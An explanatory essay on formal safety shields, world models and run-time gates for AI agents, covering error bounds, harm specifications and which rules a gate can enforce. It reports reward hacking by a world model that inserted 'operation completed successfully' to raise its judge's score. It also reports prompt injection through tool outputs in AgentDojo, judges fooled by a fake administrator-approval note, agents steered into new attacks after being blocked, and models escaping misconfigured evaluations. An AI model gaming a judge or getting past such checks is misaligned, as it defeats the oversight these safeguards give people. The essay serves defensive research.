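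Engineers can avoid much of this by replacing the command line with a set of narrower tools. Every restriction makes the abstraction smaller but also removes something the agent could do. For many business tasks that trade-off is worthwhile, and AI systems could help to write the extra tools. An agent that has to invent its own methods, by writing new programs or working with unfamiliar services, would often need an action that nobody has described yet. The shield would have to block that action until a person or a trusted procedure had worked out what it could do.

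## Does the model stay true outside the conditions it was learned in?

A shield can't be relied on if the world model behind it is wrong, even if its abstraction is small enough to compute. Engineers fit the model to data from a test server or a month of logs, for example, and the agent then works under different conditions. The damage depends on how much small model errors can grow over a long task and whether more data would remove them.

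### How a small error grows

A common measure of a model's error at one step is the *total variation distance* between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state. It is the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any event at that step. If the distance is at most ε for every state and action, the predicted and true distributions always overlap in at least 1 − ε of their probability.

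Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that each step preserves at least that share of whatever agreement is left. If harm is permanent, this gives a more general form of Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, for any agent:

|P(harm within T steps, in reality) − P(harm within T steps, in the model)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε

Suppose people accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 over a task of 1,000 steps. Even if the proof shows no risk in the model, the one-step error then has to stay below about 1 in 10 million. Confirming with 95 per cent confidence that a call goes wrong less often than that takes about 30 million trials without an accident. The shield would need that many trials for every risky call in every abstract state.

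In the worst case, the requirement really is this strict. Lobel and Parr compare a system in which a good state lasts forever with an otherwise identical one in which that state has a small, constant chance ε of turning into a bad one at each step. If the model matches the first system and reality matches the second, the real risk over T steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, even though the risk proved for the model is zero.

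Their formula improves on the older practice of adding up the errors. With an ε of 1 per cent and 1,000 steps, adding gives a meaningless 1,000 per cent, while the formula gives 99.996 per cent, which is still too weak a guarantee to be useful. For the tiny errors that a safety case needs, the two calculations agree almost exactly.

Dividing the states into cells can add an error of its own. For one example with two variables, *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) gives this error as

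N · (H₁Δ₁ + H₂Δ₂)

where *N* is the number of steps, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the cell widths, and H₁ and H₂ limit how sharply the system's behaviour changes along each variable. Halving the widths halves the error but quadruples the number of cells. Reed and Lahijanian's intervals already allow for this error, at the price of a stricter shield.

### When the bound asks for too much

The bound assumes that every step can do damage and that every error understates the danger. Most steps of an office task, such as reading a file, are harmless whatever the model predicts. If only ten of the 1,000 steps could do damage, the same guarantee would allow an error of 10⁻⁵ on each of those ten, a hundred times the earlier figure. Errors that overstate the danger don't weaken the guarantee.

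Errors also matter only in situations the agent reaches. A version of the bound in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) weights each error by how often the agent's behaviour leads to it. A 1 per cent error in a situation that comes up once in 100,000 steps then adds only 10⁻⁷ to the average error. This weighting is fair for one known agent, but it doesn't help a shield whose proof is supposed to hold for any agent. Some agents will go straight to the rare situation, and optimisation tends to lead agents to situations where the model is wrong.

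A classical shield can work without precise probabilities. The water tank's shield works as long as each fill or drain changes the level by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, no matter how often each value in that range occurs.

### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose an agent clears old files from a shared server, and engineers have logged thousands of its clean-up calls.

The model may have the wrong probabilities. It might predict that one in 1,000 calls stops halfway when the real rate is one in 100. More logs correct this, because 10,000 further calls would contain about 100 such failures.

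The model may also have a *missing outcome*. For example, the call might follow a link in a folder and delete another team's files. If nobody listed this outcome, the shield gives it a probability of zero. More logs may reveal it. An outcome with a one in 10,000 chance per call has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 calls, but less than a 1 per cent chance of not appearing in 50,000. But if none of the logged folders contained such a link, no number of calls on those folders would show the problem. And if the logs record only the predicates the engineers chose, the accident may look like an ordinary deletion.

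A *missing variable* is the worst problem. Suppose a clean-up call does harm half the time when another program is using the files, and never otherwise. The logs were recorded at night, when another program is using the files 2 per cent of the time, so they show harm in 1 per cent of calls. The new agent works by day, when another program is using the files 80 per cent of the time, so it does harm in 40 per cent of its calls. Logging another million calls at night would only make the engineers more confident in the 1 per cent figure. Baheri and Wei's test of the Markov assumption might also miss the problem, since it looks only for traces that a missing variable leaves in the logged states.

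Missing variables are a constant problem for agents that call tools. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that each call changes parts of the environment that the agent can't observe directly. Software updates have a similar effect because they may change what a call does.

Collecting more data of the same kind therefore reliably corrects only wrong probabilities. Correcting the other failures requires different data, or someone to think of the outcome or variable that the model lacks.

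The variable missing from a learned model can be an ordinary one. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, which assumed an environment different from the actual one. The missing variable was whether the agent's actions could get out of the test environment. Nothing in the data from correctly isolated tests would have led a learned model to include this variable, because its value never changed. Such a model could have predicted the effects of every command accurately and still been wrong about whose computers they would affect.

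### What a capable agent must already know

If people can't write down an accurate model, perhaps they can get one from the agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this is possible in principle. They consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such sequence, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability.

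Their procedure extracts the model by offering the agent choices. To learn how often a button opens a door, one might ask the agent to achieve either "at most 30 openings in 100 presses" or "more than 30". A competent agent picks whichever is more likely, so its choice reveals something about the true probability. Repeating the question with other numbers narrows it down. The procedure needs only the agent's behaviour, not its internal workings, and the error for a transition with true probability *P* is at most

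√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit is about 7.5 percentage points when *P* is one half, δ is 10 per cent and *n* is 101. It shrinks as the agent gets better or handles longer goals, so the most capable agents would yield the most accurate models. Richens and colleagues see this as a possible answer to the worry that agents will become too capable for the models people use to check them.

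But the formula is much less reassuring about rare events. For a harmful outcome with a probability of 10⁻⁴, it limits the same agent's error only to 0.15 percentage points, fifteen times the probability itself. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁷ would take an agent that can pursue sequences of about 22 billion subgoals. A safety case depends on unlikely transitions, and Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not have learned them.

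The proof also requires a finite environment whose rules never change, in which the agent observes everything and can get from any state to any other. The last condition means the proof doesn't cover environments where harm can be irreversible. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals, so the competence condition may be stricter than necessary. But nobody knows what an agent with a partial view of its surroundings would have to learn about the parts it can't see.

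The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have a model at all. The procedure also assumes that the agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so an agent that deliberately picked the less likely one could distort the results.

Comparing their work with earlier research, Richens and colleagues note that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a server's load and temperature always rise together. To achieve goals on that server, an agent has to know that they do, but not whether one causes the other. If someone installs a better fan, the agent needs to know the causal relationship too. A model extracted from an agent that is competent in one environment may therefore be accurate there but wrong after the environment changes.

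### World models written as programs

Another approach is the one Dalrymple and colleagues suggested, in which a language model writes the world model as a program. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, tried this on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In the latter, a character climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. Instead of one large program, their system writes hundreds of small ones, each for a single rule, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". It combines their predictions by multiplication:

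P(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ · p₃^θ₃ · …

Each *p* is one program's prediction, and each θ is a weight that shows how well the program fits the recorded play. The system discards programs with low weights. The programs can use the whole history of the game, so they don't need the Markov assumption.

From a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, the system wrote over 4,000 lines of code for Montezuma's Revenge. Piriyakulkij and colleagues then tested the code on 1,000 random frames, and on an altered version with more enemies, more ladders and a different map:

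| Montezuma's Revenge | Training frames | Test frames | Altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of moving objects predicted correctly | 93% | 76% | 83% |
| Whole next observation predicted correctly | not compared here | 31% | 43% |

The model's accuracy didn't fall in the altered game, which is a good result. But the altered game only rearranged kinds of object that the demonstration had already shown. The model would have had no program to describe a new kind of object.

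For a shield, an accuracy of 31 per cent per step would be far too low if the model had to predict the exact next state. It could still be enough if the model listed every possible next state. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say that their model tends to allow too many futures rather than too few, but they have no proof that it always does. To help the planner, they also added hard constraints that exclude scenes the system classifies as physically impossible. The planner succeeded in five of nine attempts with these constraints and two of nine without them, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. The constraints could harm a shield, however, because a constraint learned from a short demonstration can exclude something that really happens.

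The programs also depend on other software to identify the objects on the screen. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust that software by hand for each game. For an office agent, the equivalent would be deciding which facts about the company's systems to record, and whoever decides could leave out a variable the model needs.

### Predicting what software will do

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict the output of terminals, web pages, phones and other tools that general-purpose agents use. In their benchmark of 2,170 cases, a language model scores each prediction against the real output for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. It doesn't penalise errors in details that nobody could predict, such as timestamps.

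The best model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the same model without the special training and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. Factuality was the weakest of the five measures under all three judges that the Qwen Team tried. In the training run the team tracked closely, factuality improved more than the other four but remained the lowest. The score is not the percentage of correct predictions, and stronger models have appeared since. Even so, these models imitate the look of a terminal better than they predict what is in the files, and a gatekeeper needs those predictions to be accurate.

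During training, the model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions because they raised the judge's score. The Qwen Team countered this with exact checks and stricter judging. A gatekeeper using a world model with this flaw would predict good outcomes for dangerous commands.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark with one part that doesn't use judges. A program simulates a small world with fixed rules, and the language model has to predict which facts will change and to what values. The F1 score is 1 if the model predicts every change correctly and adds no false ones. Three recent models scored between 0.32 and 0.40 when they predicted how the world would develop without feedback. When they had to predict the results of a proposed plan, as a shield must, they scored only 0.14 to 0.16. This part of the benchmark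 has only six worlds, and in half of the conditions the models received incomplete rules. But the worlds had no randomness, which should have made them easier to predict than a company's network.

The training method affects how well a world model can tell the results of different actions apart. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) compares two models that started from the same network and learned from the same data. One learned to reproduce the next state of a web page in a fixed format. The other was rewarded when a separate language model could match its prediction to the real outcome, and it was better at distinguishing results. A gatekeeper needs this ability because a prediction can get nearly all of a page right and still miss the one line that shows whether a payment went through.

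Another limitation of recordings, even when the software is predictable, is that they show only the results of the actions the agent took. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) explains that an agent using a desktop program such as Microsoft Office can't go back in a live session and try the alternatives. The results of those alternatives therefore have to come from other sessions.

Even perfect predictions wouldn't solve everything. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried each candidate action in a virtual machine, took real screenshots of the results, and then reset the machine. A language model used the screenshots to choose among three actions. With a tutorial for each task, the best agent completed 71.0 per cent of 360 tasks without the screenshots and 72.3 per cent with screenshots of the next three steps. Nguyen and colleagues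 attribute the failures mainly to the language model, which often failed to determine from the screenshots whether the task was progressing or finished. They measured task success rather than safety, but Zhao and colleagues found much the same when they gave a safety gate the real next step. A classical shield uses a simple program instead of a language model to judge outcomes, but this works only if predicates can describe the danger.

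### Noticing that the model is wrong

No model of an open environment is likely to be complete, so proponents want the safeguard to account for gaps in the model. One way is to increase the uncertainty where data are sparse, as Baheri and Wei do when they treat rarely logged calls as completely unknown. Delgrange points to a related family of methods, *safe policy improvement*, which keeps every model consistent with the data and changes the agent's behaviour only if the change is an improvement under all of them. These methods need a lot of data and so far work mainly on small problems.

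He also suggests using the estimated error to limit how far ahead the agent may plan. The bound gives a simple version of this rule. With a risk budget of 10⁻⁴, an agent could plan 1,000 steps ahead if the one-step error is 10⁻⁷, but only ten if it is 10⁻⁵.

Ammann wants ARIA's modelling language to also represent *Knightian uncertainty*, which means listing possible outcomes without giving them probabilities, as Dalrymple and colleagues proposed for human behaviour. This suits outcomes that someone has thought of but never measured.

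Wider margins work well against wrong probabilities but help little when the model is missing a variable, because the data may look plentiful, as with the million calls logged at night.

The other reply is to use a run-time monitor, which compares the model's predictions with events while the agent works. If an outcome occurs that the model rules out, the monitor detects the error immediately. Wrong probabilities take longer to detect. Suppose the model predicts that a call fails 1 per cent of the time, and the monitor tests this against a rate of 5 per cent. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5 after each failure and by about 0.96 after each success, and raises the alarm when the score reaches 100. If the model is right, the chance of ever raising the alarm is at most 1 per cent. If the real rate is 5 per cent, the alarm typically comes after somewhat more than 100 calls,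 about six of which have failed.

Discovering that a model is wrong from six failed downloads is much less harmful than discovering it from six deleted databases. A monitor is therefore most useful when it also checks the model's predictions about harmless details, such as file sizes, response times and network addresses. When conditions change, these details often change before anything serious happens. For example, if a test should stay inside a closed network, a reply from an unfamiliar address suggests that conditions have changed. A program can check for such a reply without understanding what the agent is trying to do.

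When an observation contradicts the model, the system has to stop or hand over to a backup controller. Stopping also causes problems, because the open internet constantly produces things that no model predicted. If a monitor raised a false alarm on one call in 1,000, it would interrupt 63 per cent of tasks with 1,000 calls, and people would soon be tempted to switch it off.

Some assumptions can be tested before the agent acts. For example, a short script can try to reach an outside server, and the evaluation starts only if the attempt fails. The same script can run again before any irreversible action. The check takes seconds, but someone must first have written down that the network is supposed to be closed.

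## Can what must not happen be written down?

Even a perfect world model only predicts what will happen. Someone still has to state which outcomes are unacceptable, in a form that a program can check. In ARIA's founding thesis, Dalrymple gives an example. The probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000:

P( for some person v: Harmed(v) if the AI acts, and not Harmed(v) if it does nothing ) < 10⁻⁴

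The probability covers everything the modellers can't know in advance, such as the weather or a driver's mood. For each way these unknowns might turn out, the world model runs twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The formula then compares what happens to each person in the two runs. Harm that would have happened anyway doesn't count, as in the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose.

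The logic is precise, but "harmed" and "does nothing" still need definitions. Dalrymple offers the formula as an illustration and expects experts in each application to define these terms. One of the programme's original aims was to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world. It planned to do this by building a tool that non-mathematicians could use to write such specifications.

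### Who counts as harmed

The predicate "harmed" is either true or false of a person, so a bruise counts as much as a death. The formula also depends only on whether anyone is harmed, so one victim counts as much as a million. An agent with a 1 in 5,000 chance of bruising one person fails the test, while an agent with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone passes. Engineers can fix this by setting separate limits for different degrees of harm, but each limit needs its own definition and threshold.

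The limit is also extremely strict for systems that affect many people. If an electricity grid serves ten million people whose risks of harm are independent, each person's risk must average no more than about 1 in 100 billion. No grid controller could meet that if "harmed" included losing a freezer full of food in a short power cut.

The formula also doesn't specify the period the risk covers. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per day becomes 3.6 per cent over a year. A million copies of an agent, each just within the limit, would together cause about a hundred incidents.

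In a later revision, Dalrymple uses "injured" as the example and cites research by Halpern and others on quantifying harm. Injury is easier to define because doctors already record it. But an agent that works through email and payments is more likely to cause fraud or leak secrets, and a specification that forbids only injuries permits both.

### What doing nothing means

If the AI runs a power grid, "doing nothing" could mean letting supply and demand diverge until there is a blackout, or it could mean letting the previous human operators carry on. Almost any controller looks safe compared with a blackout, but to look safe compared with experienced operators, it has to avoid harming anyone they would have protected.

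The definition of "doing nothing" matters most for harm by omission. Suppose a hospital installs an AI to watch patients' monitors, and it misses an alarm and a patient dies. If "doing nothing" means that the hospital never installed the AI, the nurses would have watched the monitors and saved the patient, so the death counts as harm. If it means that the AI is installed but stays silent while the nurses rely on it, the patient dies in both runs and the death doesn't count. Under the second definition, an AI that never raises an alarm satisfies the formula, because the two runs are identical.

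Using the formula also means taking a side in an ethical dispute. Suppose a hospital's old scheduling system leads to 100 deaths a year and an AI scheduler reduces this to ten, but those ten would have lived under the old system. The formula counts the ten as harmed and does not offset them against the hundred saved. Many people would prefer to compare the totals, and others would insist that nobody may be sacrificed for the rest. Both views can be written as formulas, but there is no mathematical way to choose between them.

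Data can't fully settle whether a system meets the formula either. Imagine a trial in which 1 per cent of patients come to harm with the AI and 1 per cent without it. If the same patients would come to harm in both cases, the AI harms nobody by this definition. If they would be entirely different patients, each patient has a 1 per cent chance of being harmed by the AI, a hundred times the limit. A trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the AI. Modellers have to rely on their assumptions about causes instead.

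In the programme's second thesis, Ammann keeps the comparison with doing nothing. This comparison is a reasonable starting point for a power grid, where engineers can agree on a baseline. For a general-purpose assistant, engineers would have to redefine both terms for almost every task.

### What a gate can enforce

An observer can see only the run that happens, so a run-time gate needs rules about what the agent does. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce. It is a single-author preprint from July 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs.

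Ray's example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. It has three rules:

- It must never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

The gate decides before each action takes effect, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. It should stop every action that would break a rule and never interfere with an agent that follows them all. Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can track enough of the past to recognise the action that would break it. This extends Fred Schneider's 2000 result that monitors watching a running program can enforce only safety properties.

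The spending limit meets these conditions. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks a transfer if it would push the total over the limit. This requires a trustworthy clock, but the gate never has to interpret text. The rule about revoked access is even simpler, because the gate only has to record whether the user has revoked access.

A gate can't enforce a rule that the agent must eventually confirm every payment, because it has to allow or block each payment immediately, before any confirmation arrives. Blocking the payment may stop an agent that would have confirmed, while allowing it lets the money go even if the agent never confirms. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem. Engineers can often replace the rule with "never pay before confirming", which is a safety property and works as well for many purposes.

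More generally, a gate that blocks wrong actions can't compel right ones. For example, a gate that stops a medical assistant from sending records to a stranger can't make it warn a patient about a dangerous test result. Ray proves that letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't enlarge the set of rules it can enforce. A car's shield can brake because its designers know in advance that braking is usually safe, but nobody can write the right warning to every patient in advance.

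### Rules that nobody can analyse

A gate can enforce a rule one action at a time even if nobody can work out everything the rule implies. Whoever writes the rule might therefore mistakenly write one that never blocks anything. Every agent would comply with it, so compliance wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Ray proves that no program can detect this mistake in every case if rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that blocks an action only if a certain program eventually finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can predict this for every program.

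The question can be answered if the rules are simpler. In Ray's restricted family, counters can only go up, each is compared only with fixed numbers, and a rule about one recipient depends only on that recipient's totals. Once a total exceeds its limit, the exact amount no longer matters, so the analysis can treat all higher values as one. Because recipients don't affect each other, it needs to examine only one. The memory required grows polynomially with the size of the rules, although the time may grow exponentially.

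This family includes spending limits, rate limits and the rule about revoked access. It excludes a rule that a company must never spend more on marketing than on research, because that rule compares two counters. The restriction seems acceptable for an office agent, since most financial controls are fixed limits. But the analysis shows only that a rule can block something, and such a rule can still miss most of what worried its author.

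### When a rule needs a judge

To apply the rule about personal data, the gate has to determine whether an email contains any. A program can recognise a passport number, but not every sentence from which a reader could identify someone. The gate therefore needs a judge, usually a language model, to give each email a risk score, and it blocks emails that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more harmless emails. A classical theorem by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gives the best achievable trade-off between these errors for a given judge, and only better information can improve it. A predictor that estimates the probability of harm, such as the one Bengio and colleagues propose, has the same trade-off.

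Ray also shows how to choose a threshold with a guarantee. Suppose the accepted risk for a task of *H* steps is δ. The engineer collects *n* examples of known violations, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold at the score with this rank, counting from the lowest:

rank = (n + 1) · δ / H, rounded down

If the violations the agent proposes resemble the examples, the chance that one gets through during the task is at most δ, averaged over tasks and over possible sets of examples. A rank of zero means there are too few examples, so the gate has to block everything.

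Limiting the risk on a single action to 5 per cent requires at least 19 examples. Dalrymple's limit of 1 in 10,000 would require 9,999, and applying it to a whole task of 100 steps would require 999,999. Calibrating on whole tasks would remove the factor of 100, but someone would have to collect thousands of complete tasks and label the violations in each.

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 malicious ones from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Given one malicious and one ordinary request, the judges ranked the malicious one higher between 66 and 86 per cent of the time. At a target miss rate of 5 per cent, every gate blocked everything, because each calibration used only half of the malicious requests, which was too few. At a target of 10 per cent, the gate with Google's Gemma-2-9B as its judge missed 1 per cent of the malicious requests but blocked 78 per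 cent of the ordinary ones.

These results reflect the small dataset more than what judges can achieve. The judges received only the text of each request, without the context, and stronger models have appeared since. On a smaller set of 60 actions that Ray put together, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4 per cent of violations at the same 10 per cent target and blocked only 3 per cent of harmless actions.

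The same tool call can be authorised or unauthorised depending on where the instruction came from. In another test, Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted tool output. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs, while a 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and scored the other 108 as ties. Software that reliably records where each instruction came from could tell the two versions apart without a judge.

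Judges are also easy to mislead. Ray tested malicious requests with a short added note that an administrator had already approved them. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested. Ray's guarantee can allow for such attacks, but the allowance is the largest possible increase multiplied by the number of steps, so even a 20-point increase makes the bound useless after five steps. Such attacks don't affect the spending limit, because the gate only adds up amounts.

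### Blocking changes what the agent does next

A test on recorded actions can show which ones a gate would have blocked, but not how the agent would have responded. One agent might stop after being blocked, while another tries a different way to do the same thing. Ray proves that two such agents can look identical in every recording made without a gate and still need different amounts of blocking to be safe.

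To measure the effect, Ray ran an agent on AgentDojo tasks in which tool outputs contained hidden malicious instructions. There were 949 runs without a gate and 949 with each of two gates:

| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

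The smaller judge prevented most attacks, but only by blocking nearly four in five calls. The drop with the larger judge could be due to chance. The two gates used different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show that smaller judges are safer. In one group of 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate cut task completion from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent.

Ray then repeated 389 of the tasks and compared the results with and without a gate, task by task. For the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five succeeded only with it. For the other gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray regards the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but some of these successes may be due to chance. Even without a gate, the number of successful attacks on the same 389 tasks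 fell from 45 to 38 between the two sets of runs.

Designers should therefore test a gate with the agent running behind it, and test it again whenever the agent changes. An exact rule such as the spending limit still holds whatever the agent tries, but its effect on the agent's usefulness may change.

### How well people and models write rules

Most published results measure compliance with the written rules, not how many of the harms people care about those rules cover.

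*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule requires the agent to ask for confirmation before any transfer to someone outside the family. This catches a transfer to a Bob outside the family, but it would still let the agent send the user's entire savings to the son.

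Hand-written rules in this language stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe actions by coding agents and every hazardous action in ten categories of household task. They also kept simulated cars within the law in every scenario tested. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules instead, those rules caught 87.3 per cent of the risky code and prevented law-breaking in five of eight driving scenarios.

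On the household tasks, the o1 rules were usually right when they flagged an action, but they missed many hazards. Their precision, the share of flagged actions that really were hazardous, was 95.6 per cent. Their recall, the share of hazardous actions that they flagged, was 71.0 per cent. Out of 1,000 hazardous actions, they would catch about 710 and miss about 290, while raising about 33 false alarms.

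Recall comes closer to measuring coverage than compliance does, but it counts only the hazards that the benchmark's designers included. For driving, the standard was traffic law, and a lawful driver can still cause a crash. Predicate names can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues illustrate their predicate "is_destructive_cmd" with the deletion command "rm". A script can also destroy a file by overwriting it, which a check that looks only for known commands would miss.

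A company may already have its rules in a document. In *ShieldAgent* (2025), GPT-4o extracts each policy from such documents, along with its definitions, its scope and a reference to the source. It then translates the policies into temporal-logic rules built from a fixed set of predicates. The references help a reviewer compare each rule with the original text. But even a perfect translation covers only what the document's writers thought of. A small translation error can also change a policy's meaning. If a policy bans sharing customer data "except where the law requires it" and the translation drops the exception, an agent that follows the rule will break the law by withholding data it is required to share.

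Programmers have the same difficulty with ordinary software. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls it a grand challenge for reliable coding with AI agents. For example, a specification for a program that sorts payments might require only that the output be in order of size. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the payments that went in.

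An engineer can find gaps in a specification by checking whether it accepts deliberately wrong programs. For sorting, two conditions are enough, that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input, because everyone agrees what a sorted list is. People don't agree in the same way on what it means to harm a customer, so testing with wrong behaviours reveals only the gaps that the tester's examples happen to expose.

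### Narrow rules and refusal by default

One reply to these difficulties is to write narrow prohibitions, such as "never transfer more than £500 a day to one recipient", instead of trying to specify all harm. A gate can enforce this rule exactly, but an agent can still move £5,000 by sending £500 to each of ten accounts. A second rule that limits the daily total closes this gap, and Ray's restricted family allows such a rule, but the agent might then spread the transfers over ten days.

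Each new rule covers another harm, so a long list can cover many. But the approach works mainly by narrowing the task from "cause no financial harm" to a few limits that engineers know how to check. This is effective where a handful of limits prevents most of the damage, as in banking, but less so against an agent that searches for ways around them.

The rules can instead list what the agent may do, and the gate refuses everything else by default. This covers more attacks, since one that uses an unlisted tool fails even if nobody foresaw it. Baheri and Wei's certificate treats calls that rarely appear in the logs in a similar way.

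This approach again narrows the task. Harm can also come from permitted actions, such as an email to an approved recipient that contains a damaging lie. Refusal, like halting, works much better for a travel-booking assistant than for one that has to call an ambulance.

### Finding the missing rules

The other replies propose improving the specification itself. Ammann wants AI systems to help people explain what they want, including knowledge they have never put into words or that is spread across several people. The programme's planned auditing tools could also expose gaps in a draft. For the rule about personal data, a system might show that the assistant could send the user's medical history to their landlord, because the landlord is on the approved list. Most users would recognise that as a mistake, though few would think of it while writing the rule.

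Using AI to show people difficult cases directly widens coverage, and AI is good at producing many examples quickly. There is still little evidence that this works. The rules o1 wrote in *AgentSpec* missed 29 per cent of household hazards, but o1 is a 2024 model, and it was writing rules rather than questioning people about what they wanted. A better experiment would count how many more harms people recognise after an AI system shows them difficult cases.

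Such an experiment could also estimate how many harms are still missing, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 40 possible harms, another lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If its 30 harms are also 60 per cent of all harms, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46 different harms, so about four are missing. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same harms, which is likely if they are language models trained on much the same text. Including people with different experience would make the estimate more reliable.

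### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The 10⁻⁴ in Dalrymple's formula is a choice about how much risk to impose on other people. He acknowledges a substantial danger that specifications won't take everyone they affect into account, since the method would make AI systems follow almost any specification they receive. The programme therefore planned to fund social scientists to develop ways for different groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, and mathematical methods for reaching a compromise. Ammann likewise aims for specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

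Agreeing on a numerical limit doesn't add to the harms a specification covers. If "harmed" means physical injury, changing the limit from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ still leaves fraud out. Deliberation helps more when it starts with what should count as harm. For example, patients may know that a hospital's reminder letters reveal a diagnosis to others in their household, which an engineer might never consider. But negotiation can also narrow the specification if the parties drop a harm because they can't agree how to define it.

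All of this takes time and an identifiable group of people to consult. A national grid or a hospital has both, since regulators and patients' groups already exist. But a personal assistant may write to thousands of strangers for one user, who can choose its rules in an afternoon without consulting any of those strangers.
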